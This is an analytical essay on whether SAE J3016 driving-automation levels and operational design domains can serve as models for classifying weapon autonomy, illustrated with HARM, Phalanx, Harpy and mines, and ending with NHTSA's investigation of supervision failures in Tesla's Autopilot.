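# Driving-automation levels and operational design domains as models for weapon autonomy

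## The six levels of driving automation and the operational design domain

Driving automation is the use of hardware and software to do some or all of the work of driving a road vehicle. Engineers and regulators describe it using two concepts defined in the standard SAE J3016. Six levels, numbered 0 to 5, describe how a feature divides the driving between the human and the machine. The operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions for which the maker built the feature, including road types, weather, speeds and times of day.

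People who try to set rules for weapons that pick their own targets must similarly establish what the human still does, and where, when and against what the machine may act. The driving standard offers a ready-made vocabulary for both, but its makers wrote it only for vehicles on public roads. Any use of it for weapons is therefore an analogy and needs to be justified.

### The standard and its editions

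SAE International, an association of aerospace, automotive and commercial-vehicle engineers, first issued J3016 in January 2014. SAE took most of the levels from an earlier scheme by Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute and added a sixth, for full automation. The first edition used the phrase "driving mode" instead of ODD, but the committee later dropped the phrase because it left out many relevant conditions. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), a tenth-anniversary report, describes how J3016 began with shared technical terms and expanded over the years to cover the human roles.

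The edition in force in late 2026 is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), prepared jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). A German standards dealer still listed this April 2021 edition as current in August 2026. Its main revision clarified the difference between Levels 3 and 4, according to SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021). ISO publishes a technically equivalent text under its own number. A successor to that text has been in development since August 2023, according to the German standards institute DIN's project entry, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*.

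J3016 is voluntary and imposes no requirements, so a feature that does not meet the definition of Level 4 is not "non-compliant". SAE International calls the levels descriptive rather than normative, and technical rather than legal.

### Levels 0 to 5

The levels are based on what SAE International calls the dynamic driving task, the moment-to-moment work of operating a vehicle in traffic. It includes steering, speeding up and slowing down, detecting and classifying objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others. It excludes deciding whether, when and where to travel, which the standard calls strategic.

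Three questions are then enough to classify almost every case: who steers and controls the speed, who watches the road and responds to what happens there, and who provides the fallback, which is the response when the system fails or leaves the conditions its maker built it for. The answers in the 2021 edition are as follows.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | ODD |
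|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: Driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2: Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3: Conditional driving automation | System | System | Human, who becomes the driver | Limited |
| 4: High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
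| 5: Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

At Level 0 the driver does all the driving, though the car may warn of danger or brake in an emergency. Automatic emergency braking does not raise the level, because it acts only for a moment and does not change the driver's role. Conventional cruise control does not raise it either, because it holds a set speed regardless of the traffic ahead, and SAE International counts only sustained performance that responds to outside events.

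A Level 1 feature controls either the steering or the speed. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a steady gap to the car in front, is the usual example. A Level 2 feature controls both at once. At either level the human is still driving, however much of the work the feature does. The feature can recognise and respond to only some events, so the driver has to supervise it by watching the road and the feature and correcting it without waiting for a warning.

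At Level 3, the system performs the whole driving task while the feature is on and within its ODD, and the human no longer has to supervise. The human must still be available as what SAE International calls a "fallback-ready user", a qualified person who can respond to an alert and drive. The standard distinguishes this receptivity from monitoring with the example of a fire alarm, which a person can notice ringing without having been watching it. A typical Level 3 feature drives in dense motorway traffic and returns control to the human when the traffic clears.

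At Level 4 the system also provides the fallback, and the people on board are passengers. When a Level 4 motorway feature reaches the end of the motorway, it may prompt the person in the driver's seat to take over, but if that person is asleep, the car brings itself to a safe stop. The 2021 revision tried to sharpen this distinction between Levels 3 and 4. A feature that can park itself on the hard shoulder only when there is a clear one alongside is still Level 3, because a Level 4 feature must be able to reach a safe stop whenever it needs to.

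Level 5 removes the remaining restriction, so a system could drive anywhere in its region of the world, and in any road conditions, that a typically skilled human could reasonably manage. No system had reached Level 5 as of early 2026, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's reference page *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE*.

### What a level describes

A level describes the feature in use and applies only loosely to the car as a whole. One vehicle may offer adaptive cruise control at Level 1, motorway assistance at Level 2, a traffic-jam feature at Level 3 and automated valet parking at Level 4. With all of these switched off, it operates at Level 0.

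The maker assigns the level according to its design intent, meaning the roles it expects the human and the system to play. SAE International concedes that no complete set of tests could verify the level. Human failings do not change it. A person who falls asleep while a Level 3 feature is driving remains the fallback-ready user, even though that person can no longer do the job. Technical failings do not automatically change the level either, so a Level 5 design would not drop to Level 4 because it met one road it could not handle. Likewise, a prototype that its maker intends for Level 4 counts as Level 4 even while a test driver supervises every mile from behind the wheel.

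The level therefore describes what the driver and the system are each supposed to do. It does not show that they can do it, and some drivers have badly misunderstood what Level 2 requires of them.

SAE International also treats the level numbers as labels rather than a ranking (nominal rather than ordinal), and rules out fractions such as "Level 2.5". A higher number does not mean a safer or more sophisticated system. Driverless airport shuttles, which have run for decades on fixed courses with barriers to keep everything else out, qualify as Level 4. A Level 3 feature that handles mixed traffic on open roads in bad weather is much harder to engineer. The shuttle has the higher number because its surroundings are simple enough that it doesn't need a human to take over.

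### The operational design domain

As the shuttle example shows, a reader learns little from the level alone and also needs to know the ODD. SAE International defines the ODD as the operating conditions under which a system, or a feature of it, "is specifically designed to function". These include restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and the required presence or absence of certain road or traffic features.

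One of the standard's examples is a feature that drives only on controlled-access motorways, in low-speed traffic, in fair weather, and on well-maintained roads with good lane markings and no construction work. These conditions make up one ODD, and the feature works as designed only when all of them are met. Snow takes it outside the ODD even if traffic is slow and the lane markings are clear. Other ODDs are defined mainly by location. The standard describes a driverless vehicle that operates only on a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour, and a lorry that collects parts from a geofenced seaport (one with a virtual boundary) and takes them along a single prescribed route to a warehouse 30 miles away.

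An ODD is part of the design, so it stays fixed while conditions on the road change. If rain starts or roadworks begin a mile earlier than expected, the vehicle may now be outside its ODD, so someone or something has to monitor whether it is still inside.

Makers design Level 3 and 4 features to monitor the limits of their ODD, prevent activation outside them, and begin a fallback when the vehicle is about to leave them. Level 1 and 2 features also have limited ODDs, but the driver decides whether it is appropriate to switch them on or off. The standard does not guarantee that a Level 2 system will recognise when it is outside its ODD.

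The boundary of an ODD is also less sharp than a list of conditions suggests. SAE International gives the example of a Level 3 motorway feature that requires clearly visible lane lines. On a short stretch where the paint has worn away, the system keeps driving by using other information, such as a digital map or the path of the car ahead. When the lines later disappear for longer, it prompts the human to take over. Strictly read, both stretches lacked something that the ODD requires. The standard allows the system to tolerate a brief lapse, so the system that the ODD is meant to limit also helps determine whether the vehicle has left it. This seems a reasonable engineering compromise for a car.

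Levels 1 to 4 have limited ODDs mostly because the technology is limited. For example, a maker may be confident that a feature works on motorways but not on country lanes, so it limits the ODD to motorways. Commercial considerations can narrow the ODD further, as when a company expects no revenue in a district or wants to manage its risk. Level 5 differs from Level 4 only in that its ODD is, by definition, unlimited. A Level 5 car could still pull over and wait in a white-out snowstorm, since a human driver would have to do the same. It could also be restricted to the United States for legal or business reasons and remain Level 5, provided that the restriction was not due to the technology.

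In principle, the level, which specifies who does the work, is independent of the ODD, which specifies where and when. SAE International calls the pair a "usage specification" and holds that an accurate description of any feature from Level 1 to Level 4 needs both. The airport shuttle, the valet-parking feature and the robotaxi are all Level 4, so the ODD is needed to tell them apart.

### When the system cannot continue

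Three more terms describe what happens at the edge of the ODD, or when something breaks.

The **fallback** is the response to a relevant system failure or an exit from the operational design domain (ODD). A human can perform it by taking over the driving or stopping the vehicle safely, and an automated system performs it by bringing the vehicle to a safe stop.

A **takeover request** ("request to intervene" in J3016) is an alert from a Level 3 system that the fallback-ready user should promptly perform the fallback. The system can keep driving for at least several seconds after issuing the alert.

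The **minimal risk condition** is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The vehicle may stop in its lane, pull onto the shoulder, or return to its depot, depending on the failure and the surroundings.

SAE International treats driving and fallback as distinct abilities and says that a system may have one without the other. A Level 3 system may drive well in a traffic jam but be unable to handle the crash scene at the end of it. The scheme works for cars because they nearly always have a tolerable fallback. Stopping can be dangerous, especially in a live lane, but it is usually better than continuing to drive when the system cannot handle the situation.

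### Autonomous weapons and the loop

The SAE International committee avoids the word "autonomous". In robotics the word once meant having the ability and authority to make decisions independently, but the committee says casual use has broadened it to mean little more than "automated". It adds that even the most advanced driving system does not govern itself, since it runs on algorithms and follows its users' commands.

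Military policy instead made "autonomous" its central term. Under the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, as reissued in 2023, a weapon system is autonomous if it can select and engage targets with no more input from an operator after somebody has switched it on. The weapon does not have to learn, move or be sophisticated. The department classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected. The directive also addresses limits of time and area, which are closer to an ODD than to a level of automation.

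Besides the official terms, people speak informally of a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop, which is the cycle in which a person or machine finds a target, decides to attack it and attacks. A hypothetical gun with a radar, guarding the perimeter of a base against drones, illustrates the difference.

- With a human *in* the loop, the gun detects a drone and aims, but fires only when an operator has chosen or approved that target.
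- With a human *on* the loop, the gun selects and fires by itself while an operator watches and can stop it.
- With a human *out of* the loop, the crew switches the gun on and it selects and fires with nobody supervising it in a position to step in.

The gun in the second arrangement is autonomous under the US definition even though the operator can stop it, because it can still select and engage targets without further input. The department classes it as "operator-supervised", a subcategory of autonomous weapons. People who hear that a human is on the loop may wrongly assume that the human approves each shot.

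Even with nobody in the loop, somebody decided to switch the gun on at that base that night. The loop terms don't cover that decision, much as J3016 excludes the choice of destination from the driving task. They also don't specify the conditions in which the gun operates. "On the loop" could describe a gun that runs for ten minutes over an empty sea or for a month beside a busy road, just as "Level 4" covers both an airport shuttle on an enclosed course and a taxi in a city.

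Weapon autonomy has the same gap that car engineers filled with the ODD, but it is unclear which driving-automation concepts would still work for a weapon. A carmaker defines the ODD for a machine designed to avoid hitting anyone, on roads where most other people also want to avoid collisions. Takeover and fallback assume a human with time to respond or a safe way to stop.

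## Placing weapons on the driving scale

The simplest way to borrow from carmakers would be to give every weapon a number from 0 to 5. A procurement official could then ask for "Level 3" and a manufacturer would know what to build, and diplomats could ban everything above an agreed number. The case for such a scale depends on three premises:

1. A weapon has one continuous task comparable to driving.
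2. Designers can divide that task between human and machine in ordered steps, each handing over more than the last.
3. A higher step means less human control, or more risk.

This section tests the premises against four real weapons. J3016 assigns no level to any weapon, so the placements are illustrative. They apply the standard's three questions, about the moment-to-moment work, the monitoring and the fallback.

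### Four weapons and their levels

The American high-speed anti-radiation missile, or HARM, homes in on enemy radars. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives HARM as the example of a missile that is useful only if its crew launches it at a specific radar. The missile has a range of 90 kilometres and stays in the air for about four and a half minutes.

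During those minutes the missile steers itself and responds to what it senses, with no driver to take over, which looks like Level 4. J3016, however, leaves the choice of destination out of the driving task. A weapon's nearest equivalent to a destination is its target, and the debate over autonomous weapons is about the choice of target. The missile is at Level 4 for flying but Level 0 for choosing what to hit. The US Department of Defense classes such missiles as semi-autonomous based on how the target is chosen.

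If only a weapon's travel after launch counted, navies would have reached Level 4 during the Second World War. Germany's Zaunkönig ("Wren") torpedo ran straight for 400 metres, then switched on two underwater microphones and steered towards the noise of a ship's propeller. Submarine crews still had to find a ship and fire the torpedo at it.

**Phalanx** is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that the US Navy and others mount on warships as a last defence against incoming missiles. In its automatic mode, the gun searches, detects, evaluates whether an object is a threat, tracks it, fires and checks for a hit. The crew watches and can stop it.

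The crew's role resembles that of a Level 2 driver, but the gun's resembles Level 4 because it completes the whole job within very narrow conditions, like the airport shuttle on its fenced course. J3016 would normally assign the level by design intent, but here the designers intended both a gun that can finish an engagement unaided and a crew that supervises it. Supervision is also less effective than it is in a car. Scharre and Horowitz say that operators of supervised defences in general, including the Patriot missile system, may be too late to prevent a wrongful engagement, though they can stop the system from continuing.

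The Israeli **Harpy** is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area looking for something to attack. Its operators launch it without choosing a particular target. It flies a search pattern and, when it detects a radar that meets its criteria, dives into it without human supervision. Its maximum range of 500 kilometres and top speed of 185 kilometres per hour imply that it can stay airborne for at least 2.7 hours.

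Harpy fits Level 4 better than the other three weapons because it does everything itself within limited conditions. But HARM's flight was also rated Level 4. Both weapons home in on radars, and Scharre and Horowitz point out that a loitering munition's sensor and software may be no more sophisticated than a guided missile's. Rating both Level 4 leaves out the most important difference between them, whether a person chose the radar.

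A simple landmine is a pressure switch attached to an explosive. Once soldiers have laid it, no human does anything further, so every column of the J3016 table would read "system". That suggests Level 4, or even Level 5, since the mine will go off under anyone, in any weather, for as long as it works. But J3016 counts only sustained performance, which is why automatic emergency braking is Level 0, and a mine acts only for a moment. A mine can therefore be placed at the top or bottom of the scale, depending on which rule one applies first.

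People who write about autonomous weapons generally exclude mines. Scharre and Horowitz explain that a mine is simple and therefore predictable, that it cannot move, and that its users know where it is if they keep accurate records and control the area. But the people who laid the mine don't know who will step on it. The exemption is harder to defend for the encapsulated torpedo mine, which waits on the seabed until a ship passes, then opens and releases a torpedo that pursues a nearby target. Scharre and Horowitz think this weapon has more in common with Harpy than with an ordinary mine, and in 2015 they listed one model, the PMK-2, as in service with Russia and China.

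### Three dimensions in place of one number

Scharre and Horowitz advise against searching for a unified set of levels. They argue that "autonomy" refers to at least three different things, which vary independently.

The *human-machine relationship* is the one that people describe with "in", "on" and "out of" the loop.

Machines differ in *complexity*. "Automatic" devices, such as toasters and tripwires, have simple mechanical responses. "Automated" systems follow more elaborate rules. The most complex machines learn or direct themselves in ways nobody could predict by inspecting the code. The boundaries between these categories are vague, and engineers disagree about where a given system belongs.

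The *task* is whatever the machine does without a person. A toaster and a mine are both simple, and both work with the human out of the loop, but the mine's task is to kill people. CNAS's *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), which described the same scheme to diplomats discussing autonomous weapons, ranks the task as the most important of the three. One can then ask separately for each task whether a person does it, the machine does it under supervision, or the machine does it and nobody can intervene.

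Applied to the four weapons, the scheme separates things that the driving levels run together.

| Weapon | Who or what selects the specific target | Human role once it is active | Complexity | Possible J3016 level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARM, fired at a known radar | The crew | Little or none | Homing sensor | 4 for the flight, 0 for the choice of target |
| Phalanx, automatic mode | The gun | Watches, can halt it | Radar and programmed rules | 2 by the crew's role, 4 by the gun's |
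| Harpy | The munition | None | Homing sensor, possibly no better than a missile's | 4 |
| Simple landmine | The mine's trigger | None | Mechanical switch | 0, 4 or 5 |

The human has the same role with Harpy as with the mine, but the two weapons differ greatly in complexity. HARM and Harpy may be similar in complexity, but they differ in who selects the target. A single number could record one of these columns accurately, but it would leave out the others.

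### Whether a weapon has one task

Driving also consists of many activities, so the comparison doesn't fail just because weapons do several things. J3016 can treat steering, speed control and watching the road as a single task because a driver does them all together, continuously throughout the trip.

Attacking a target is more spread out than driving. Scharre and Horowitz list finding, tracking and identifying possible targets, drawing an operator's attention to them, aiming, selecting which ones to attack, ranking them, timing the shot, homing in, and detonating. Some of these tasks may take hours and others milliseconds, and different people and machines in different places may do them.

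Their account of air combat beyond visual range shows how much automation varies between the parts of an attack. A computer finds a distant aircraft by radar and passes the information to the pilot, who cannot see the aircraft, even in a picture. The pilot considers its height and speed, whether it returns a friendly identification signal, and the wider situation before deciding whether to fire. The missile may launch without any data on that particular aircraft. It flies to a point in space, switches on its seeker and homes in on whatever matches its target profile. The pilot has to time and aim the launch so that only the intended aircraft will be in the seeker's view when it switches on.

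Machines performed nearly all of these functions. The pilot's only function was to decide that these aircraft should be attacked. A level based on the share of work done by machines would therefore be high, and would wrongly suggest that the human hardly mattered. Scharre and Horowitz report that a NATO policy document reached a similar view and recommended referring to "autonomous functions" instead of calling a whole vehicle autonomous.

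A defender of levels can answer by grading only the selection and engagement of targets, which US policy already singles out. This is sensible, but it makes the comparison with driving much weaker. Selecting a target is a decision that a person makes at a particular time, or that a machine's rules determine, whereas driving continues for as long as the car is moving. The comparison works best for air defence. A Phalanx crew on watch scans and responds for hours, much as a driver does, and the gun can take over all of that work. The comparison is weak for a missile in flight and fails almost completely for a mine.

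### Whether the steps have an order

The driving levels are labels, but from Level 1 to Level 4 the system takes over more of the human's roles at each level and keeps those it already had. A feature labelled Level 4 therefore also steers and monitors the road.

Weapons engineers can automate functions in almost any order. They automated the homing torpedo's final approach decades before anyone automated the search, and an armed drone could fly itself home while leaving every targeting decision to its operator. Anyone drafting a numbered scale therefore has to rank the functions, and existing scales rank them differently.

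One engineer adapted J3016 directly. Overclock (2022), in *Human-Machine Teaming and Autonomous Lethal Weapons Systems*, a post on a personal blog, offers these steps:

- 0: the operator has full control.
- 1: automation helps with such things as targeting and stabilisation.
- 2: the operator may hand control to the automation but can override it.
- 3: the automation may take control if it detects that the operator is impaired.
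- 4: the automation operates the weapon, but a human must approve each kill.
- 5: the automation makes the kill decision without guidance or approval.

This informal sketch has no official standing, but it shows the difficulty clearly. The operator has more say over each death at step 4, where the weapon cannot kill until somebody agrees, than at step 2, where it can kill unless somebody stops it. Step 3 also reverses the driving standard, in which a Level 3 system hands control to the human when it cannot handle the situation. A reader commented that landmines are already autonomous lethal weapons, which Overclock called an excellent point, but the scale has no obvious place for them.

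Developers in Ukraine have produced a different kind of sequence. The Fourth Law, a company that makes guidance modules for small attack drones, publishes a five-step roadmap, which Ukraine's Arms Monitor's *The Fourth Law* describes:

1. guidance over the last stretch to the target
2. autonomous bombing
3. autonomous search and destroy
4. full navigation without GPS
5. autonomous take-off and landing

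The roadmap as described there does not mention SAE. Its most consequential change, from targets picked by a person to targets found by the drone, comes in the middle. The steps above it concern navigation and airfield work, which a drone could do while a human chose every target. The numbers seem to follow the order in which the company hopes to build these capabilities. A reader who took them for degrees of lost human control would rank autonomous landing as a greater loss than autonomous target-finding.

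The company's existing products also show that a weapon can move up such a list without selecting its own targets. Its first module takes control for roughly the last 500 metres, so that the drone reaches its target even if jamming cuts the radio link. The Kyiv Independent notes that a pilot must still select and lock on to the target with this kind of last-mile targeting. Once the operator has designated a target, the second module works out when to release a bomb, allowing for speed, wind and altitude, then drops it and returns the drone to its operator. Both modules are semi-autonomous under the US definitions, although they occupy different steps on the list.

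*Autonomy of UAVs* (Muraviov, 2026), a paper for an engineering conference in Kyiv, comes closer to the driving levels. It classifies drones by how much the operator is involved and what decisions the drone can make, though its abstract does not mention SAE either. Levels could at least be ordered by operator involvement, but a drone that needs no help with navigation and constant help with targeting would still be hard to place.

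Other accounts of the war don't use numbered levels. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), found that Ukraine has no formal legal or policy definition of autonomy. Ukrainian firms develop separate software modules for navigation or target recognition and fit them to many kinds of drone. In Euromaidan Press's *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer with Ukraine's National Guard called the result "task-level autonomy" and listed tracking, assisted navigation, terminal guidance and visual locking. When a unit can add functions to a drone one module at a time, the crew learns more from a list of functions than from a level.

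The disagreement among scales is not new either. Scharre and Horowitz observe that different writers' levels "rarely match up", and that the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, discarded the idea of levels in a 2012 report on autonomy.

### Whether a higher step means less control or more risk

This premise is partly right. If a weapon does the same job in the same place but no longer has an operator approving each shot, there is one fewer chance to catch a mistake. CNAS likewise says that whether a human is in, on or out of the loop matters for the risk of the machine getting something wrong.

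The premise that more automation means less control breaks down in comparisons between different weapons, partly because its truth depends on the kind of control. Scharre and Horowitz argue that guided munitions have given humans more control over force, because an air force that once had to carpet-bomb a city can now hit one building, or one floor of it. That is control over where the explosion happens, which is separate from control over whether it should still happen. A cruise missile may fly for several hours, and the person who launched it may have no up-to-date view of the target when it arrives. Added guidance improved accuracy without giving anyone a way to change the decision after launch, though some later missiles carry a radio link that allows this.

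Risk is even less closely tied to the level of automation. Scharre and Horowitz write that the danger of an autonomous weapon varies with whether it moves, how large an area it covers, whether civilians are likely to be there, whether it attacks objects or people, and how much it can destroy. None of these factors depends on how work is divided between human and machine. A bomber whose crew makes every decision can do far more harm over a city than an automatic gun shooting at missiles over open water. The supervised defences in the 2015 paper had the narrow role of protecting bases and crewed vehicles against missiles, rockets and aircraft. A minefield on a path that villagers use is a much simpler machine but far more dangerous to the people nearby.

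The level number does not measure safety even for cars, so using it to measure a weapon's danger goes beyond its intended purpose.

The Villani report of 2018, a French review of artificial intelligence policy led by the mathematician and legislator Cédric Villani, drew on the driving levels to propose a scale of weapon autonomy, mainly to educate people and calm the debate. The scale would run from landmines to remotely operated systems and automatic missile defences. Landmines would fall outside the discussion because advances in AI don't affect them. Remotely operated weapons, missile defences and torpedoes would not count as lethal autonomous weapons either. The report suggested that the public worries about an equivalent of Level 5, a machine that could adapt to any situation as a human can, and noted that many experts thought such a machine distant and very unlikely.

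Distinguishing remote control from independent action would ease some disputes. But Level 5 is a poor threshold for concern because it measures versatility, and a weapon doesn't have to be versatile to kill someone whom no person chose. Harpy can do only one thing, in conditions that suit it, yet it already selects its own targets. If governments waited for a military Level 5 before becoming concerned, they would overlook every specialized weapon that finds and attacks targets on its own, including ones that engineers can build now.

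### A shared vocabulary, and Kaber's objection

The best defence of levels is the much more modest claim that the people who buy and fly military drones need a common way to tell engineers what they want, and that a rough scale is better than none.

In *Beyond Pixie Dust*, a Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies report, Penney, Olsen and Deptula (2022) make this case for uncrewed aircraft that would fly alongside crewed fighters and bombers. They complain that people in the US Air Force treat autonomy as "pixie dust" to be sprinkled over hard problems. Pilots cannot say how much autonomy they need, engineers cannot turn pilots' wishes into a design, and the resulting misunderstandings lead to mistrust and failed programmes.

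Their remedy has five levels of increasing autonomy, which apply within three categories of a pilot's work rather than to the aircraft as a whole. *Core* covers flying and navigating, *mission* covers such things as managing sensors and releasing weapons, and *teaming* covers working with other aircraft. Engineers then work out what technology and data each function requires. As a hypothetical example, a squadron might ask for level 5 in navigation and level 2 in weapon release. The squadron and the engineers could discuss that request, and either could object to it.

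The arrangement meets much of the criticism above because it grades functions separately instead of treating them as a single task. It would work less well if users named only a broad category. Managing a sensor and releasing a bomb both fall under Mission, so a buyer who asked only for "Mission level 4" would obscure the decision to release a bomb, which most needs stating. The scheme is meant for writing requirements and building trust, which are reasonable uses and don't depend on higher levels being riskier. It would be unreasonable to use it for a treaty that prohibited everything above level 3.

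It is less certain that levels help engineers design anything. The idea has a long history in human factors research, the study of how people work with machines. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* traces it to work by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, and describes a paper in which David Kaber of North Carolina State University reviewed criticisms of it. Jamieson and Skraaning go further in their reply to Kaber, *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. They question whether existing human performance data can support design decisions in complex workplaces, and they doubt that such frameworks offer useful input for highly automated systems. Their doubts count against the engineering half of the Mitchell proposal. A shared scale could still help a pilot and an engineer understand each other better, even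 if it didn't predict how well the crew would perform.

Kaber raises the more basic objection that autonomy has no levels. Automation can come in degrees, because a designer can always automate one more function. But if autonomy means self-government, a machine either governs itself or does not, and talk of "partial autonomy" confuses autonomy with automation. By this strict definition, none of the four weapons is autonomous. The SAE committee says much the same about cars.

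That meaning is too strict to help much with weapons, since the crew of a radar station is in equal danger whether or not the Harpy above them governs itself. But a narrower version of the objection works well. In any particular attack, a person either decided to strike that specific target or did not, so no intermediate steps are necessary. Scharre and Horowitz base their definition of an autonomous weapon on this distinction, and suggest "human-targeted" and "self-targeted" as plainer terms than "semi-autonomous" and "autonomous". The mine, Harpy and Phalanx in automatic mode are self-targeted, and HARM is human-targeted.

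Even this division is not sharp. A missile that switches on its seeker after launch will home in on any matching target it finds, and the crew can say they chose the target only because the missile has so little time and space to find another. With more fuel and a wider search area, it would at some point become a loitering munition, perhaps with the same sensor and software. The HARM missile can fly for about four and a half minutes, and the Harpy loitering munition for more than two and a half hours. A level of automation does not specify flight time or the area a weapon can search in that time.

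## Level 2 confusion and the supervision of weapons

The crew of an automatic gun like Phalanx and the driver of a Level 2 car both watch a machine do most of the work and step in when it goes wrong. Millions of drivers have done this on public roads, and investigators have examined hundreds of the resulting crashes in detail.

A Level 2 feature steers and controls the speed, but the driver has to supervise it throughout. On most trips nothing needs correcting. After a few hundred uneventful miles, the driver has little to do and some reason to think the feature is reliable, and so starts to think about something else. Then the car meets something the feature can't handle, such as a fire engine parked across the lane, and neither the driver nor the car reacts.

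Attention fades even without automation. Missy Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who directs George Mason University's autonomy and robotics center, measured people's brain activity during four hours in a simulated car. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), she reports that activity dropped on average after about 20 minutes, even when the participants were driving.

Mica Endsley, a human factors researcher and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, calls the wider problem the automation conundrum. The more reliable the automation, the less likely its supervisor is to know what is going on and be able to take over when it fails. Suppose, using invented figures, that a feature makes a dangerous mistake once every 1,000 miles and drivers catch 99 in 100 of them. One mistake then goes uncaught every 100,000 miles. If engineers cut the mistakes to one every 10,000 miles but drivers relax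 and catch only 80 in 100, one goes uncaught every 50,000 miles, twice as often as before. Another tenfold improvement would cut that to one every 500,000 miles if drivers still caught 80 in 100. Better automation can therefore make supervised driving more dangerous before making it safer.

Drivers can fail as supervisors through three faults, which need different remedies:

- They may not know what the feature can do, and expect it to brake for the fire engine.
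- They may not know which mode the car is in, and think it is steering when it has stopped doing so. Engineers call this mode confusion.
- They may know both of these things and have stopped watching anyway.

### What the Tesla investigation found

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021, after Teslas crashed at scenes where emergency crews were working. Autopilot combines adaptive cruise control with a lane-keeping feature called Autosteer, and Tesla classifies it as Level 2.

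The closing summary, NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), covers 956 reported crashes. Investigators set aside 489 because there was too little data, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off, or the crash was otherwise unrelated. They sorted the remaining 467 into three groups. NHTSA did not classify the crashes by what the driver knew or believed, so the last column of this table is an inference.

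| What happened | Crashes | Likeliest fault |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the car hit something in its path that an attentive driver could have avoided or hit less hard | 211 | Not watching |
| The driver's steering switched Autosteer off by accident and the car left the road | 111 | Mode confusion |
| The car lost its grip, for example on a wet road, and left the road | 145 | Not knowing the feature's limits |

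Thirteen of the frontal crashes were fatal, killing 14 people. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives timings for 109 of the frontal crashes. An attentive driver would have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact in 59 of these, and at least ten seconds before in 19 of those 59. Only eight hazards were in view for less than two seconds. In 82 per cent of the 135 incidents where investigators could reconstruct the driver's response, the driver braked in the last second or not at all.

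These drivers had passed the car's own test of attention, which before the recall relied largely on whether the driver was holding the wheel. Holding the wheel is easy to measure but is poor evidence that the driver is watching the road. The Drive's *Tesla Nearing Recall for Autopilot as Feds Escalate Investigation* describes 11 crashes from an earlier stage of the inquiry in which the data indicated hands on the wheel, yet the driver took no evasive action in the last two to five seconds. Four of the 11 cars had never issued an attention warning.

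The mode-confusion crashes owed more to the design. Autosteer resisted a driver who tried to adjust the steering, then switched off if the driver pushed hard enough, while the cruise control kept the car moving. Of the 55 such crashes that NHTSA analysed in detail, 43 happened less than five seconds later. Even a driver who is watching the road closely can fail to notice that the car has stopped steering. Other makers' systems paused lane-centring while the driver steered and then resumed it.

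In the low-grip crashes, drivers were using Autopilot in conditions outside Tesla's recommendations, a choice that J3016 leaves to the driver at Level 2.

None of these figures is a crash rate. Tesla mostly receives data only on crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and NHTSA notes that airbags deploy in only 18 per cent of crashes reported to US police. The files also exclude cases where a driver noticed the hazard and braked in time. They show how supervision failed in several hundred cases, but not whether people drive more safely with or without Autopilot.

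NHTSA concluded that Tesla had paired weak checks on the driver with a system that did a great deal and was easy to switch on. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings and reduce mode confusion. NHTSA later closed the investigation and, the same day, opened another into whether the recall had worked. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes after the remedy and Tesla's statement that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse that part.

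Similar crashes have continued. In October 2026 a Tesla drove through a closed stretch of motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, the driver reportedly told investigators that he was asleep with Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more extensive driver-assistance system, switched on. Investigators had not confirmed that the system was on. The following month, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described further deaths recorded in federal filings. The filings are partly redacted, so the public can learn little from them about the cause.

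### What the names suggested

NHTSA also criticised the name "Autopilot", which in its view suggests that the driver is not in control. Rival carmakers mostly chose names with words like "assist" or "team".

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US non-profit, asked 2,000 drivers what they thought would be safe while using various driver-assistance systems. The drivers were given only the name of each system, with no brand or description, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla's Autopilot System Confuses Drivers About Extent of Automation* (2019). FenderBender's *Tesla Drivers Confused by Autopilot Mode* reports that 48 per cent of those asked about Autopilot thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, and 6 per cent thought it would be safe to nap. The name "Autopilot" also led substantially more people than the other names did to think it would be safe to read a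 book or send a text.

The survey is good evidence of what the word conveys to someone who knows nothing else about the product, but weaker evidence about owners, who have a manual, on-screen warnings and some experience with the car. That experience may correct a false impression, or strengthen it if nothing goes wrong for months.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) filed a complaint about Tesla's advertising, citing the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and a claim on Tesla's website that the system could make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) reports that the department adopted a judge's finding that both terms were misleading. The department stayed the suspension of Tesla's manufacturing licence and gave the company 60 days to address its use of "Autopilot"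 or lose its dealer licence for 30 days. Tesla had already changed "Full Self-Driving Capability" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

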